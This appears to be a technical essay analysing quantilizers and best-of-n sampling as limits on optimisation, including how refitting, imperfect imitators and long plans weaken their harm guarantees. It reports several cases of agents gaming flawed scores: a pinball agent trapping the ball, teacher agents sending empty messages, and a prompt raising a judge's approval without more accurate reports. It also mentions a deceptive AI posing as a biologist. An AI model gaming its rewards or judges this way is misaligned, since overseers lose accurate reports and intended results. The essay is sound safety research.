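A quantilizer's goal can be unlimited. The fund-management agent always prefers more money, but it can't pick a plan more than ten times as often as the managers would. A homeostatic agent has a limited goal but an unlimited search, which is why it may lock the heating switch. If heating engineers would lock the switch in one home out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer modeled on them would lock it in at most one out of 1,000, however much that improved its chances of meeting its goal.

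The same reasoning answers Stuart Armstrong's objection that a satisficer may build a maximizer. As MIRI points out, a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution.

This protection limits what the agent can do. Jermyn (2022) argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. A model of good human biologists is very unlikely to take over the world, and for the same reason it is very unlikely to make discoveries far beyond theirs. Keeping the top tenth is only a modest improvement and takes about ten samples per answer. A designer who wants a more capable agent can lower q, which clearly weakens the guarantee, or improve the base distribution, which may weaken it in a way that is harder to notice.

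### Refitting the base distribution

One way to improve the base distribution is to learn it from the quantilizer's own choices. In a comment on Jermyn's post, another researcher describes feeding a model's outputs back to it as training data. The designer would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist, but the model's standard for "pretty good" would rise over time.

Suppose the designer refits the base distribution to the quantilizer's choices after every round. If the first round selects from the top tenth of the original actions, the second selects from the top tenth of those, or the top 1% of the original. In general, a quantilizer that selects from the top fraction q each round is selecting from the top qⁿ of the original actions by round n. If the fund managers' harmful plans rank highest, selecting the top tenth makes their share of the choices grow tenfold each round until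 the quantilizer chooses only harmful plans.

| Round | Share of original plans selected | Ceiling on expected harm | Actual expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

By the third round, the agent picks a harmful plan every time. By the sixth, the guarantee allows a million times the expected harm of imitating the managers and no longer rules anything out. In every round, the quantilizer makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the current base distribution, so a check against that distribution finds nothing wrong, just as a drive can look normal while its setpoint drifts.

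The calculation assumes that the ranking stays fixed and that each refit copies the selected actions exactly. If the designer corrects the ranking between rounds, the second round may favor different actions, and the actions left after both rounds need not be the top 1% by either ranking. But an action that ranks high both times still becomes up to 100 times as likely, so the guarantee weakens just as fast.

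Inexact refitting could help, because a model trained on a limited sample may lose some rare harmful actions. It could also hurt, because the model may give some probability to actions that were never in the original distribution, and the original guarantee doesn't cover those.

Adding fresh human data to each refit helps less than one might expect. Let m be the share of fresh human data, and let r be how many times as likely the top-ranked actions are under the quantilizer as under the original distribution. The refitted base distribution makes them (1 − m)r + m times as likely, and the next selection divides that by q:

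next r = ((1 − m)r + m)/q

With q = 0.1, r starts at 10 in the first round and develops as follows.

| Share of fresh human data | r in round 6 | r in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | No limit |
| 50% | about 35,000 | No limit |
| 90% | 55 | No limit, rising by 9 a round |
| 95% | about 19 | 19 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

The guarantee settles at a fixed level only if the human share is greater than 1 − q, here 90%, because each selection makes the top-ranked actions ten times as common. The fresh data must also come from people the agent has not influenced. If fund managers copy the agent's plans, their data will bring the agent's earlier selections back into the base distribution.

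A designer can instead limit the total amount of selection in advance. For example, six rounds with q = 0.68 select about as strongly as one round with q = 0.1. Another commenter on Jermyn's post suggests training a student model on filtered outputs to avoid sampling many times. This is one round of refitting, and it adds no risk if the designer then samples from the student without selecting again.

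Changes to a prompt also accumulate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes selecting once among a model's answers from repeatedly revising a system against a fixed scorer, where an exploit can carry over to later inputs. In one production system, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the defects the system reported were no more likely to be real. Because this was a single revision, it shows that a higher score can persist without more accurate reports, but not how quickly such gains compound.

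### When the base distribution is an imitation

A designer rarely has the true distribution of human actions, so in practice the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people. Even if that model is never refitted, the guarantee only limits the quantilizer's harm relative to the harm the model would do, which may be greater than the harm people would do.

Training does little to prevent this, because it penalizes an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people really do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Assigning 0.1% to an action that no person would take adds only about 0.001 to the imitator's average log loss. If that action does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from it is zero when people act, 1 when the imitator acts, and could be 10 when a 0.1-quantilizer based on the imitator acts.

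*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why more data may not solve the problem. It analyzes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about a person's behavior, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and discards those the evidence contradicts. One hypothesis is that the agent should act like the person. A slightly longer one is that it should act like the person until it snows in July, then do whatever gets the highest score. If it has never snowed in July, both have made the same predictions, so no amount of past data favors one over the other.

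The second hypothesis has less weight only because its description is longer. If the extra part takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about 2⁻²⁰, or a millionth, of the first one's weight. When it does snow in July, the imitator assigns a probability of about one in a million to behavior the person would never show. A single 0.1-quantilizer raises that probability to at most one in 100,000, but six rounds of refitting after the snow could make the behavior routine.

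More experience rules out switches that depend on events the imitator has already seen, but others always remain. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

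### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, using an agent with a limit on its KL divergence from the base model rather than a quantilizer. To calculate this divergence, divide the agent's probability of each action by the base model's, take the logarithm, and average over the actions the agent takes. GRPO also uses KL divergence to penalize departures from the starting model. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of at most 2.3 nats (natural-logarithm units), and six rounds of refitting raise that maximum to 13.8 nats.

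A KL limit is looser than a quantilizer's because it restricts an average rather than each action. An agent with a budget of 10 nats could spend half its time on an action the base model would take once in 485 million tries. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make no action more than about 22,000 times as likely as the base model does.

In the experiment, the agent played a teacher talking with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's base model. The agent received more reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), over which the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

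The agents learned to send empty messages, because the student tended to reply with empty messages of its own and the classifier scored those as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Agents with a 20-nat budget also removed blank lines to fit more empty replies into the conversation. They used much of their budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

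A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from the people the imitator copied. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with little divergence from it. It didn't test their claim that nearly optimal plans tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it scored well.

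The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives an action a 5% chance and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the chance that a person would do something, so the quantilizer's guarantee again applies to the harm that people would do.

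This imitator becomes less likely to ask for help over time. But nobody knows how to build it efficiently, so there are no experiments with it. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set of hypotheses with several separately trained models, though they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Tests of quantilizers

In the most direct experiments, Carey (2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*) gave agents a flawed score in three simple games and measured how well they did by the score the designer cared about. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that ranked highest on the flawed score.

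| Game | Flawed score | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers for endless points |

The quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but those that used larger shares hardly improved on imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" gives a more favorable impression.

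Hopper is a special case because people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to get higher true scores, so selecting for lean also selected for skill. Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed anything, and quantilization didn't help there. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, where the top 1% was about four games. A quantilizer that learns from so few examples may copy them badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover copying errors.

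### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a close relative, best-of-n sampling, is widely used. A language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single sample. Best-of-10 therefore has the same upper bound on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer.

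Experiments with large n show that this ceiling can mean little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for selection by the reward model alone and then for a method that also penalizes unusual answers.

| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, best n | With penalty, n = 512 |
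|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty comes from a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. It predicts badly on unusual answers, where the reward model is also less reliable, so Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error from the score. On the last two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, scoring 22.1% on BigBench-Hard at n = 512, so using the reward model made the choice of answers worse on those problems.

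None of this contradicts the harm bound. With n = 512, the bound allows any mistake to become 512 times as common, so it doesn't limit mistakes that the model already makes more than once in 512 answers. It is mainly useful for harms that are very rare in the base distribution.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a sharper account of ordinary errors. They measure the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers as the root mean squared error. Choosing the best of n samples can make any answer at most n times as common, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n and the typical error by at most √n. If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it could reach 0.5 with 100 samples and cover the whole scale with 400. More samples are also more likely to include a very good answer, so quality tends to rise before it falls.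 Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the losses do grow at about the √n rate.

The alternative to best-of-n chooses answers with a probability that depends on how far the score exceeds a cutoff. This caps how much more likely any answer can become, however many samples the model produces, so it works much like a quantilizer with a gradual cutoff. In the paper's tests on GSM8K, best-of-n got worse as n grew, while the alternative did not. But the best cap depends on how inaccurate the reward model is, which the designer may not know.

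Designers can also try to learn how hard to select. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. When it rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which their method finds using answers that have both reward-model scores and true scores. That n is right only for the base model that produced those answers. If designers later retrain the model on its selected outputs, the same n applies a second round of selection on top of the first, so they would have to measure the best n again.

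### Harms that the guarantee misses

A relative guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If one human plan in a million does a billion units of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 units, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it to 10,000. Prompting a model to act like an unusually capable person may make this worse. Jermyn imagines the model playing a brilliant biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier, or, after harder selection, a deceptive AI that pretends to be such a biologist. One commenter replies that a quantilizer needs to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model it samples from. That is fair, but being safer than a maximizer helps only if the base distribution is safe, and the same commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the selection.

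Hidden benefits can also break the guarantee. The proof assumes that the agent's score leaves out only harms, but human actions also do good that no score records. Suppose nine plans in ten each do 1 unit of unrecorded good and the tenth does 9 units of unrecorded harm. The average is zero, so the managers seem harmless. If the harmful tenth ranks highest, a 0.1-quantilizer does 9 units of harm every time. Carey proved that the guarantee can be adjusted if there is a known limit on hidden benefits, and that without a limit on hidden benefits or harms, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Designers can therefore use quantilizers with more confidence for narrow tasks, where the score covers most of the good an action can do.

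Long sequences of actions are harder to deal with because an agent that selects from the top tenth at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times as likely, just as six rounds of refitting can. If each step does its own separate harm, the total is still at most ten times the human level, because that limit holds at every step. The problem arises when the harm comes from the combination of steps. Six payments might each look ordinary but together empty an account. The agent might make that exact series every time, even if human clerks would make it only once in a million times.

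The usual reply is to rank complete plans and sample once from the top tenth, which brings the factor back to ten. But on a long task, this improves each step much less than selecting at every step does. If a task has 1,000 independent steps and the quality of each varies with a standard deviation of 1, sampling from the top tenth at every step improves each one by about 1.75 on average, while sampling once from the top tenth of complete plans improves each by only about 0.06.
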